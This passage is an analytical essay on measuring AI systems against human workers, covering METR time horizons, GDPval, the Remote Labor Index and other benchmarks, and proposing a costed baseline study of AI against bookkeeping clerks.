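METR measures an AI system's horizon as the task length at which it reaches a fixed success rate, usually 50%. If failures are counted against METR's human testers, as they are for AI, the testers have a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours. The curve fitted to their results gives them a success rate of about 22% on METR's longest tasks. An AI system that succeeded on 35% of those tasks would do better than the testers, even though its 50% horizon would be well below the length of the tasks.

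So there is a good argument for plotting success against task length for both people and AI and finding where the curves cross. Below the crossing point the system is more reliable than the testers, and above it the testers are more reliable. If both follow METR's logistic curve, the crossing point t* is:

log t* = (β_AI × log h_AI − β_H × log h_H) / (β_AI − β_H)

The letters mean the same as before, and H stands for the human testers. For GPT-5, the curves crossed at about four and a half hours, nearly twice its 50% horizon.

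Once AI catches up, the two curves fall at nearly the same rate, so the denominator is close to zero and the result becomes very unstable. For Claude Opus 4.5, the crossing point came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. It drops to 36 minutes assuming better-motivated people would have succeeded about twice as often on the longest tasks.

The main objection to using the testers' success rates at all is that they depend on motivation. A contractor who is stuck after five hours can move on to another job, whereas an employee with the same bug has to keep going or ask someone. METR paid extra for speed or success, according to the blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, but a bonus for speed can encourage people to drop a task that is going badly. An AI agent keeps working until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or computing.

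The objection shows that METR's human success rates are probably too low, especially for long tasks, but not by how much. It doesn't justify using 50% instead, because nobody has shown that professionals succeed half the time at any particular task length. An evaluator who wants this comparison should pay mainly for correct solutions, give people and AI the same deadline, and record why each failed attempt ended. A wrong answer submitted after three hours should count as a failure, but an attempt cut off by a lost internet connection should not.

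### METR's results in November 2026

By 2026 METR's tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, it published results on a harder set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that public models are quickly getting better at skills used in AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Kwa and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, while *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives about four months for METR's later, larger task set.

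According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the November set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended ones. Models are still improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check.

Models do less well on tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

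METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found a similar contrast inside AI companies. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models do worse on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original suite.

One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on problems that a program can grade. According to METR's January note, any task that a program can grade can also become training material, so it is hard to build such tasks that don't overstate how well models do on real work.

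### Turning timed attempts into a percentile

A time horizon does not show how workers differ from one another. METR reduces each task's human results to one typical time and then measures only the AI's chance of success. Adding human success rates would not fill this gap. Suppose professionals as a group solve 22% of attempts at some type of long task, and an AI system solves 50%. If every professional has a 22% chance, the system is better than all of them. If 22% of professionals always succeed and the others never do, the system is at the 78th percentile. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if the same people attempt several tasks.

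Survival analysis can recover part of this from timed attempts, as long as the evaluator keeps the failed attempts in the data. Suppose ten programmers attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Five solve it, after 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 hours. Two quit, after 2.5 and 4.5 hours, and three work until the limit without solving it.

The usual technique, the Kaplan-Meier method, goes through the solution times in order. At each one, it calculates the fraction of people still working who don't finish at that time, and it multiplies these fractions together. The fraction is 9/10 at one hour and 8/9 at two hours. The person who quits at 2.5 hours then leaves the calculation, so seven people are still working when someone finishes at three hours, and the fraction is 6/7. The product is 0.69, so an estimated 69% of programmers would need more than three hours. The estimate is the same at four hours because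 nobody finishes between three and five hours.

A new programmer who solves the task in four hours is thus faster than about 69% of the group. Counting only the five successes would put her ahead of just two of them, or 40%. The typical time also changes, from a geometric mean of 2.8 hours among the successes to an estimated median of six hours for the whole group.

The method assumes that people who quit would have done about as well as those who kept going. This is doubtful, because most people quit because they are stuck. If neither quitter would ever have solved the task, half of the group would still be unfinished at six hours, whereas the method estimates 41%. An evaluator can report both figures.

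Ranking by speed is a bigger problem for AI systems. A system that solves the task in ten minutes beats all ten programmers on time, and one that fails beats none of them, so the "percentile" mostly reflects whether the system succeeded. Speed is worth reporting, especially alongside cost, but it shouldn't be used as a measure of skill. It is better to give everyone the same deadline and rank what they have produced by then.

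For RE-Bench, Wijk and colleagues at METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts in 2024. In one task, participants speed up a piece of code as much as they can. Scores are continuous, so someone who makes little progress gets a low score instead of disappearing from the data, and 82% of the attempts scored above zero. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Changing only the time allowed could therefore change who ranked higher, so anyone reporting a percentile from such a study has to state the time allowed.

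Those agents are now long out of date. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was passing METR's thresholds in 86% to 100% of its runs on four RE-Bench tasks where its predecessor had often failed. But these pass rates don't show where the model ranks among the human experts. To calculate a percentile, an evaluator would have to go back to the continuous scores and count how many experts the model outscored on each task.

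The 71 attempts were spread over seven tasks, or about ten per task. If a model outscores eight of ten attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for its percentile runs from the 49th to the 94th. Most of the experts made only one attempt, so beating 80% of attempts is closer to an 80% win rate than to the 80th percentile of experts. Having the same 60 people each do five or six shorter tasks would give a better estimate of where a model ranks among experts.

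Another recent METR design would suit this purpose with small changes. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained AI model further. It randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot was meant to compare the two models as assistants, but everyone had the same task and deadline, so running an AI system alone on the same script would show how many of the AI-assisted participants it outperforms. Finding its percentile among unassisted people would require another group working without AI.

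Long tasks make all of this very expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Two people per task might be enough to estimate how long the task takes people, but not to estimate a percentile. At the same hourly cost, the 29 people needed to place a system above the 90th percentile would cost about $290,000 for a single 32-hour task.

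## AI output compared with professionals' finished work

Using work that a professional has already finished is cheaper than paying people for new attempts. An AI system gets the same assignment, and judges compare the two results. GPT-5.5 scored very differently on two large benchmarks that use this method. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that the model's work beat or tied with the professional's in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, human judges found its work good enough on 6.25% of projects. Neither figure is a percentile, because each assignment normally comes with only one person's work.

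### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

To choose GDPval's occupations, Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and looked in each for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They had the model GPT-4o label every O\*NET task as digital or not, and counted an occupation as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

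Professionals in these occupations wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the original scores come from this public set. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a professional. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price quote for a prospective client. The professionals estimated that a task takes about seven hours on average, and other experts checked their estimates.

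The task writers were a select group within their occupations. They needed at least four years of experience and a record of promotion and management, and they had to pass an interview and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten for the full set, and those accepted had an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the writer's work with an AI system's, without being told which was which. Each system did every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, so each system had nine comparisons per task.

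In September 2025, the best system was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. In April, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The April figures combine wins and ties, which can hide large differences in how often models win outright. In February, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, while the standard GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. Pro's lead was three points on wins and ties combined but ten points on wins alone.

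OpenAI's later announcements are less useful for comparing AI with people. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, gives only Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. As Brand and Burnham described this version in February, an AI judge compares models with one another and never sees any human work. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 254 points above GPT-5.5, so the judge should prefer its work to GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra without a GDPval score. TechRepublic found this odd in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026), since OpenAI's president was saying that the "AGI era" had begun. The 84.9% from April is therefore several model generations old.

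The scores also depend on how much guidance the prompt gives. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the task prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully before submitting them raised its win rate by five percentage points.

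Some tasks have become easier over time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the public tasks assume a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a system with web access can now look up what happened.

### Why a GDPval score isn't a percentile

When judges prefer an AI system's price quote to the one on file, they have compared the system with only one account manager, whose quote might be better or worse than most account managers would produce. If every rank among account managers is equally likely for the system beforehand, one win against a randomly chosen account manager gives a 95% interval for its rank from about the 16th percentile to the 99th.

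Adding tasks makes the win rate more precise but doesn't fix this problem. With 220 tasks, a score of 84.9% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. To convert a win rate into a percentile, an evaluator needs to know how much of the variation in quality comes from lasting differences between workers. The GDPval data can't show this because no two professionals did the same task. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% would also have to be lowered to 67% before conversion, so that each tie counts as half a win.

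If the task writers are also better than the average worker in their occupations, the scores understate how the AI systems rank among those workers, but nobody knows how much better the writers are. A strong CV is limited evidence that someone does a particular task well, so the writers may be closer to average than their careers suggest. Still, they had a clear advantage because they wrote the assignments themselves, drawing on work they knew, and a colleague with the same job title might have produced something worse from the same request.

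Results for single occupations are much less certain than the overall score. If a system wins four of the five public tasks for an occupation, the Wilson interval for its win rate runs from 38% to 96%. The nine comparisons per task do little to reduce this uncertainty, because all nine use the same professional's product. The public tasks also cover only 14% (208 of 1,470) of the O\*NET tasks listed for the 44 occupations, so even a well-measured percentile would apply to a fairly small part of the work.

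### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists mostly of work that freelancers had already completed. The researchers advertised on the freelance marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each existing project, which includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. From 550 submissions and some examples found elsewhere, they kept 240 projects in 23 categories, such as 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio. The original work took an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633 per project, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200.

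The researchers recruited 358 freelancers who had verified accounts and specialised in the relevant kind of work. On average, they had worked 2,341 hours on Upwork over 89 jobs and earned $23,364. Brand and Burnham describe about 2,000 hours and $23,000 as minimums, but Mazeika and colleagues give them as averages, so some freelancers must have had less experience. Average earnings divided by average hours come to about $10 an hour. This figure is crude, and pay on a global platform depends on where people live as well as how good they are. Still, these freelancers are a different group from GDPval's task writers, whose former employers include Goldman Sachs and Apple.

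Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and choose one of three verdicts. The lowest is that a reasonable client would not accept the AI's work as the commissioned job. The middle verdict is that the client would accept it and that it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work does. The highest is that it is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that get one of the top two verdicts.

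Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project but found that it often missed what mattered. A design could meet every item and still look amateurish, so they switched to a single overall judgement with written reasons. Three people now judge each project, and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators. Because almost every project fails, agreement would be high even by chance. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time.

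At the benchmark's release in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%, and the Center for AI Safety reported in mid-2026 that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Fable 5 still led the 15 systems on Scale Labs' leaderboard in July. Anthropic has released newer models since then, so the best available system could probably do better. Scale Labs gives no margin of error for these rates. A score of 15.8% is equivalent to 38 of 240 projects, which gives a Wilson interval of about 12% to 21%. The interval for 2.5% is about 1% to 5%, so the improvement is much too large to be chance.

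Some of the rise came from better working conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newest models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts the way a demanding client would. Better models must also account for a good part of the rise, since Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Claude Opus 4.8 with the same kind of set-up. That comparison isn't perfectly even, because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, though Fable 5's output also costs more.

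Specialists can often easily spot the remaining faults. In one project, a client wants an existing engagement ring redesigned around a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version is far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone are crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety doesn't think a client would accept it. Evaluators blamed poor quality for 46% of earlier agents' failures, missing or unfinished parts for 36%, and broken or incorrect files for 18%. A single failure could have several causes.

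The freelancers' work scores 100% by construction, because the evaluators use it as the standard. Nobody knows how a second freelancer would do with the same brief. Freelancers who lost the client or gave up halfway had no finished work to sell, and the others probably chose samples they were proud of. If other specialists would pass on only 50% of these projects, a system that passes on 15.8% is much closer to them than it appears from the published figures.

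The benchmark's Elo ratings simplify the human side even more by treating all the freelancers as one competitor, whose rating Mazeika and colleagues fix at 1,000 points. An individual freelancer's rating could be well above or below that.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, from Mercor, the company behind the accounting study. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks for investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. An AI system works in a simulated computer environment with many files, some of them duplicates or leftovers from unrelated projects. In one task, it must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, using a file system that also contains another client's documents. An AI judge checks its answer against a list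 of facts.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Mostly written answers | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Source of tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts and made harder for AI | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Materials | Only what is needed | Many irrelevant files | Only what is needed |
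| Standard | As good as the professional's work | Facts on a checklist | Acceptable to a client and as good as the freelancer's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The evidence that task length explains the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is weak. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but a much lower score than GDPval. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as the time a human needed rose, and if anything it rose slightly. Models still can't do some jobs that are quick for a specialist, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours. In GDPval, however, win rates are highest on tasks under two hours and lower on longer ones. Length seems to predict difficulty among fairly similar office tasks, but not across work as varied as music, animation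 and architecture. For this reason, the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons from its results.

Different acceptance standards probably explain little of the gap between GPT-5's results on GDPval and on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5's work on GDPval beat the professional's 39% of the time, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. When other experts rated the losing work, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was usable but not as good as the professional's. At most about 18% of GPT-5's GDPval work was therefore unfit for use (0.61 × 0.29 ≈ 0.18). Yet GPT-5 passed on only 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects. The two sets of judges may have meant somewhat different things by acceptable work, but that could hardly turn a success rate of over 80% into one below 2%.

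The media and the software probably matter most. GDPval tasks mainly require text and Microsoft Office files, which models handle well. Remote Labor Index projects require work that someone has to see or hear to judge, partly because the index excludes projects that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. When early agents succeeded, it was mostly at editing sound, generating images, writing reports and retrieving data. The work is also harder because the agents use Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360. They have to use free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD, and a freelancer who suddenly had to switch programs would also do worse for a while.

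Self-contained instructions can't explain this gap, because both benchmarks supply everything the system needs and little else. Such instructions may help explain why APEX-Agents is harder than GDPval, and GPT-5's trouble with the shortened GDPval requests is consistent with this. But Mercor's task writers also used AI models to make the tasks more difficult, so a score of 30% partly reflects their effort to write tasks that models would fail. Brand and Burnham suspect that the system's tools also hurt its performance. It had to manage 79 of them, many of which only repackage ordinary programming tools that models can already use.

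None of the three benchmarks lets a system ask a client what she wants, show her a draft or respond to her complaints. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that workers delegate more and spend more of their time planning and checking, not that AI can replace them outright. Checking takes much of the time, since GDPval's graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess work that would take a professional 404 minutes to produce. Someone who tried GPT-5 once and redid the job whenever the result was worse than a professional's would finish only 1.12 times as fast as without AI, although the model was 90 times as fast as a person. The same calculation gives a speed of about 2.4 times for a score of 84.9%, ignoring the model's running time.

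### Paid jobs and code reviews

Upwork tested whether AI can finish jobs that clients have paid for, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. According to *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, from the trade publication People Managing People, the company selected 322 jobs that clients had posted and freelancers had completed to the clients' satisfaction. Expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job. An AI agent was counted as completing a job only if its work met every criterion marked critical or important.

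Claude completed 39.8% of the jobs, Gemini 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. After one round of feedback from the expert freelancers, the rates rose to 51.2%, 32.3% and 33.5%. Upwork's researchers acknowledge that they didn't let the agents try again without feedback, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt. The reviewers were also among the platform's best, with perfect job success scores, so an ordinary colleague's comments might help less.

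The agents did best at web and software development and worst at administrative support, where two of the three models completed 6% of jobs. Employers often try to automate administrative work first because it looks simple. One sample job was to filter a spreadsheet of mobile apps to those from US companies and find marketing contacts at each company. The agent failed this job both with and without an expert's help.

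These rates could be too high for freelance work in general, because Upwork included only fixed-price jobs with a clear scope and excluded complex ones, which make up most of the work on its platform. They could also be too low, because the agents had no web search or extra tools, the models are now old, and one missed requirement was enough to fail a job. The freelancers' own work might not have passed every time either, since a client can be satisfied with work that misses a criterion someone else wrote later.

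Programming allows a clearer comparison between strict human standards and automatic scoring, because programmers already use tests to check whether code works. Maintainers may still refuse to merge working code into a project because it is hard to read, lacks tests of its own or breaks the project's conventions. In 2025, METR tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers, judging the code as a whole, considered none of it ready to merge as it stood.

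FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, applies production standards to AI-written code. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported scores of 29.3% for Fable 5 and 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, which uses automatic tests, the same models scored 80.3% and 69.2%. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the production standards may account for only part of the difference in scores. The gap between the models also depends on the benchmark, with Fable 5 scoring about 1.2 times as high as Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and more than twice as high on FrontierCode.

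*FrontierCode 2.0*, which Cognition launched in October 2026, grades each change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%. Maintainers also reject many changes from people, so a 49% merge rate could be poor or excellent compared with that of a project's usual contributors.

People who judge a whole piece of work aren't always harsher than automatic scoring. A reviewer may forgive a missed checklist item if the work is otherwise good, and an automatic test may reject a correct solution that its designer didn't expect. But in the programming and design examples, the automatic or itemised check covered only some of what a client or maintainer cares about, and the AI's work was weaker on the rest. An evaluator who ranks workers and AI by such a check should expect the AI's percentile to fall when people judge the whole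 product. How far it falls depends on how often human work fails for the same reasons.

### What several workers per task would add

GDPval would need the fewest changes to produce a percentile. If 36 account managers each did the five public tasks for their occupation, and graders scored their work together with the system's, an evaluator could count how many of the 36 had a lower average score than the system. At GDPval's average cost of $361 per product, the managers' work would cost about $65,000 for this one occupation, before paying the graders. The true cost would probably be higher, because the $361 figure is based on median wages.

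Data from even a few occupations would help convert the results OpenAI has already published into percentiles. The conversion requires knowing what share of the differences in work quality comes from lasting differences between workers, which the evaluator could estimate from the repeated tasks. That share might vary between occupations, such as lawyers and software developers, so the evaluator should choose occupations that differ a good deal.

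The Remote Labor Index is harder to convert into a percentile because nobody does all 23 kinds of work. If the categories were equal in size, a designer who succeeded on every project in her own field and on none elsewhere would have an automation rate of 4.3%, well below Fable 5's 15.8%. Fable 5 could therefore outrank nearly every individual freelancer on the whole benchmark and still do worse than a specialist in the relevant field on most projects. A client who wants a ring redesigned needs to know how the system compares with jewellery designers, so each percentile should cover one specialty. Each category has about ten projects on average, which is enough for a rough comparison if several specialists do all of them.

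Pass-or-fail verdicts would also leave many freelancers tied, because each has so few projects. Evaluators of the Remote Labor Index already compare AI systems more finely by judging which of two results is closer to completing the project. They could include several freelancers' work in those comparisons to give each freelancer a separate Elo rating instead of one shared rating of 1,000.

For Upwork's jobs, the most useful addition would be to mark the freelancers' accepted work against the same criteria, which would take little effort. This would show whether an AI completion rate of 40% is far below the human rate or close to it. A percentile would require several freelancers to do each job.

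APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, so it would be the easiest to give to many people. Having 36 lawyers do five tasks each would take about 360 hours. But the task writers made the questions hard for AI models in particular, so the result would probably understate the models' rank on a lawyer's ordinary work.

With FrontierCode, maintainers would review changes by several programmers and the AI system without knowing who wrote them, and the evaluator would compare merge rates. The choice of programmers could matter more than their number, because familiarity with a project probably affects merge rates, as it affected the speed of METR's contractors and maintainers. The same system might therefore rank high among newcomers and low among regular contributors.

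## A baseline study designed for one occupation

The study proposed here would test a claim by an AI company that its system performs at or above the 90th percentile of US bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. Nobody has run it, and a pilot would have to check several of its assumptions. Bookkeeping is a good occupation to start with because clerks do most of the work on computers, much of it has right answers, and the US government publishes detailed figures about the job.

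### The claim in full

The company's sentence leaves out most of what a test needs. A testable version would be:

"Version V of the system, working alone on computer-based bookkeeping tasks with two hours for each, has an average score at least as high as 90% of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks employed by US organisations would get. The comparison assumes that the clerks do the same tasks in the same time, without AI, and try their best."

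The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,532,400 jobs in the occupation in 2025. The median wage was $24.36 an hour. A tenth of clerks earned less than $36,000 a year, and a tenth earned more than $74,550. Because the study recruits through employers, the claim covers only employees, not self-employed bookkeepers.

Some clerks are specialists, so a system could outscore them through breadth alone. Each clerk therefore states beforehand which of the tasks she has done in the past year, and the study reports a second percentile that compares each clerk with the system on those tasks only.

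### Choosing 16 tasks

O\*NET's *Task Statements* counts a task as core only if at least 67% of workers call it relevant. This threshold excludes payroll and bank reconciliation, so the study starts with all 28 tasks that O\*NET OnLine lists for the occupation. It then drops tasks that need cash or office machines, and those that are part of nearly every other task, such as operating accounting software.

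| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Recording | Code supplier bills; post a week's transactions; match orders with invoices; transfer journal entries to the general ledger |
| Checking | Find errors in a colleague's postings; reconcile a bank account; trace differences between a supplier's statement and the ledger; prepare a trial balance |
| Paying and billing | Run a payroll; prepare supplier payments (with a misleading instruction); issue customer invoices; chase overdue accounts |
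| Reporting and requests | Answer a manager's questions from the accounts; complete a payroll tax form; compare spending with a budget; keep a small company's books over two weeks |

Four tasks per group is a provisional number. The evaluator would use logs from accounting software at a few dozen firms to measure how clerks spend their time, then adjust the number of tasks in each group to match. Experts then write three versions of each task, and the evaluator picks one at random. The other 32 versions stay in reserve.

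The two-week task has four half-hour sessions. Each session starts from the books as the clerk or the system left them, so early mistakes can cause problems later. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes a 2025 benchmark in which AI models kept a software company's books for a year. After the first month, the best models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's, but the models' errors later compounded to more than 15%. Those models are old, and the task can reveal only part of this problem because two weeks is much shorter than a year.

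The misleading instruction is based on a mistake a model made in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 160 bookkeeping tasks set in invented companies. Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and wrongly released $15,000. In the proposed study, a project manager writes in an update that a disputed invoice is "cleared for payment", but the company handbook requires written approval from the controller. Anyone who messages the controller learns that the invoice must not be paid.

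Two other tasks omit information the clerk has to ask for, such as a new employee's pay rate. Benchek and colleagues removed 24 such tasks from their pool, partly because someone would have had to answer the questions, and they acknowledge that this leaves out a skill accountants use constantly. In this study, a staff member plays the manager and answers clerks and the system from the same script.

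APEX-Accounting also kept the tasks that AI models found hardest. This study avoids that bias by not running any AI system on the tasks until the final 16 are fixed. Two accountants new to each task first solve it from scratch to catch errors in the answer key. When Benchek and colleagues did this for 20 tasks, the new answers differed from the key on only 3 of 276 marking criteria.

### Recruiting 150 clerks

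The evaluator picks about 95 employers at random, with each employer's chance of selection proportional to the number of clerks it employs. The evaluator then picks two clerks at random from each payroll, rather than letting managers choose whom to send. This gives about 190 clerks, or about 150 if a fifth drop out.

The evaluator can check the sample's mix of industries against Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. Professional, scientific and technical firms have 14% of the clerks' jobs, construction 8%, retail and wholesale 7% each, and healthcare and social assistance 6%. A sample of 150 should therefore include about 21 clerks from the first group, 12 from construction and 9 from healthcare and social assistance. If it doesn't, the evaluator reweights the results.

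The study takes 32 hours, or four working days, of each clerk's time, so many employers will refuse. Spreading the sessions over eight weeks would help, but the firms that agree will probably still be unusual. To correct for this, the evaluator gives a 20-minute anchor test to about 600 clerks, including the 190. The evaluator also states in the final report how many employers and clerks refused and how many clerks quit.

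### Conditions and pay

Everyone uses QuickBooks, a simulated email account and a spreadsheet program. Some clerks use other accounting software at work, so everyone first gets a paid half-day to practise and to read the invented company's handbook and past accounts. The system gets the same files, the same two hours per task and the same chance to message the manager. It does each task ten times, and its score is the average of all ten runs.

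The proposed study would bar clerks from using AI. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on biology tasks, enforced the same rule for its human experts by taking screenshots as they worked and comparing their answers with AI-generated ones. The proposed study would use both checks, though comparing answers is less effective for bookkeeping because correct reconciliations look much alike whether a person or an AI made them.

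Clerks earn $36.54 an hour, which is one and a half times the median wage, plus $10 for each task that meets a fixed quality standard. They get no bonus for speed.

### Blind grading

Two accountants separately grade each piece of work against about 14 yes-or-no criteria. Before grading, staff put all the work into the same template, and every grader sees work from the clerks and from the system. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026), which plans a large study with language teachers, expects teachers to mark down answers that they believe came from AI. After each verdict, graders guess who did the work, which shows whether the blinding was effective.

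Yes-or-no criteria should keep disagreement between graders low. In APEX-Accounting, pairs of experts agreed on 92.8% of criteria. At that rate, two graders would disagree on roughly 2,400 of this study's 33,600 criteria. A third accountant could settle those in about 80 hours, at two minutes each.

Software can check some of the work more reliably than people. *FinBalance* (2026), a benchmark of reconciliation tasks, runs a model's journal entries through a fixed ledger and checks whether the resulting balance sheet is correct. This distinguishes bad entries from arithmetic mistakes. In one of its tests, 52% of entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, so the criteria should also cover the evidence for each entry. Human graders judge the rest, such as the email to a customer, because Lyu and Thompson found that AI judges were inconsistent about what counts as acceptable.

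### The decision rule

The evaluator publishes the analysis plan before testing anyone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to state what result would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they registered it in advance, and this study can specify that result in exact numbers. Each person's score on a task is the share of criteria met, rescaled so that no task dominates the overall score, which is the average of the 16 task scores.

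With 150 clerks, a system must outscore at least 143 for the 95% Wilson interval to lie wholly above the 90th percentile. If it outscores 127 or fewer, the interval lies wholly below, and the claim is refuted. Anything from 128 to 142 is inconclusive. A system that would outscore 95% of all clerks on these tasks would pass only about half the time, while one that would outscore 98% would almost always pass. The evaluator has to widen the interval if the sample needs uneven weights or if clerks from the same firm tend to get similar scores.

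These thresholds allow for error from the choice of clerks but not from the choice of tasks. Suppose lasting differences between clerks account for 20% of the variance in scores on a single task, and the system's results vary between tasks as much as a clerk's do. The system would then have to outscore about 147 of the 150 clerks to show that it reaches the 90th percentile on bookkeeping tasks in general. The plan therefore includes a second interval that allows for both sources of error. If a system passes only the first test, the result supports a claim about these 16 tasks only.

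The supplier payment task also has a rule for critical errors. Peh and colleagues suggest calling an error serious only if, among other conditions, a competent person working without AI would almost never make it. The pilot can test this condition by measuring how many clerks pay the disputed invoice. If a third of them do, the task is probably unclear and needs rewriting.

Ten runs are too few to show that a system is safe on this task, since ten clean runs are still consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. The system therefore does the task 59 times and passes only if every run is clean, which shows with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%. The accounting software records whether the payment went out, so the extra runs need no graders. Even a system that makes the error in 1% of runs would fail about 45% of the time. An evaluator who wants to allow one error needs 93 runs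 and has to say so in advance.

The average score can also hide how rarely a system completes a task without error. In APEX-Accounting, Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 9.5% of its runs. The baseline study therefore also reports how often clerks and the system complete a task without error, though this figure doesn't affect the verdict.

### The budget

Testing takes 4,800 hours (150 clerks × 16 tasks × 2 hours). The clerks produce 2,400 pieces of work, and two graders spend half an hour each on every piece, which takes another 2,400 hours. At the clerks' median wage, the testing costs $116,928. At the median wage for accountants and auditors, $40.23 an hour in O\*NET's *National Wages*, the grading costs $96,552. The total is $213,480.

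The real cost would be higher. People want more than their usual wage for extra work, and the graders should be experienced, so their pay in the table is the 75th-percentile wage for accountants, $52.80 an hour. The hours for writing tasks, the fee for the short test and the staff costs are guesses.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' testing time | 4,800 hours × $36.54 | $175,392 |
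| Practice half-day | 600 hours × $36.54 | $21,924 |
| Quality bonuses | 150 clerks × $100 on average | $15,000 |
| Grading the clerks' work | 2,400 hours × $52.80 | $126,720 |
| Grading the system's work | 160 hours × $52.80 | $8,448 |
| Settling disagreements | 80 hours × $52.80 | $4,224 |
| Writing and checking 48 task versions | 960 hours × $52.80 | $50,688 |
| Short anchor test | 600 clerks × $25 | $15,000 |
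| Recruitment and supervision | | $60,000 |
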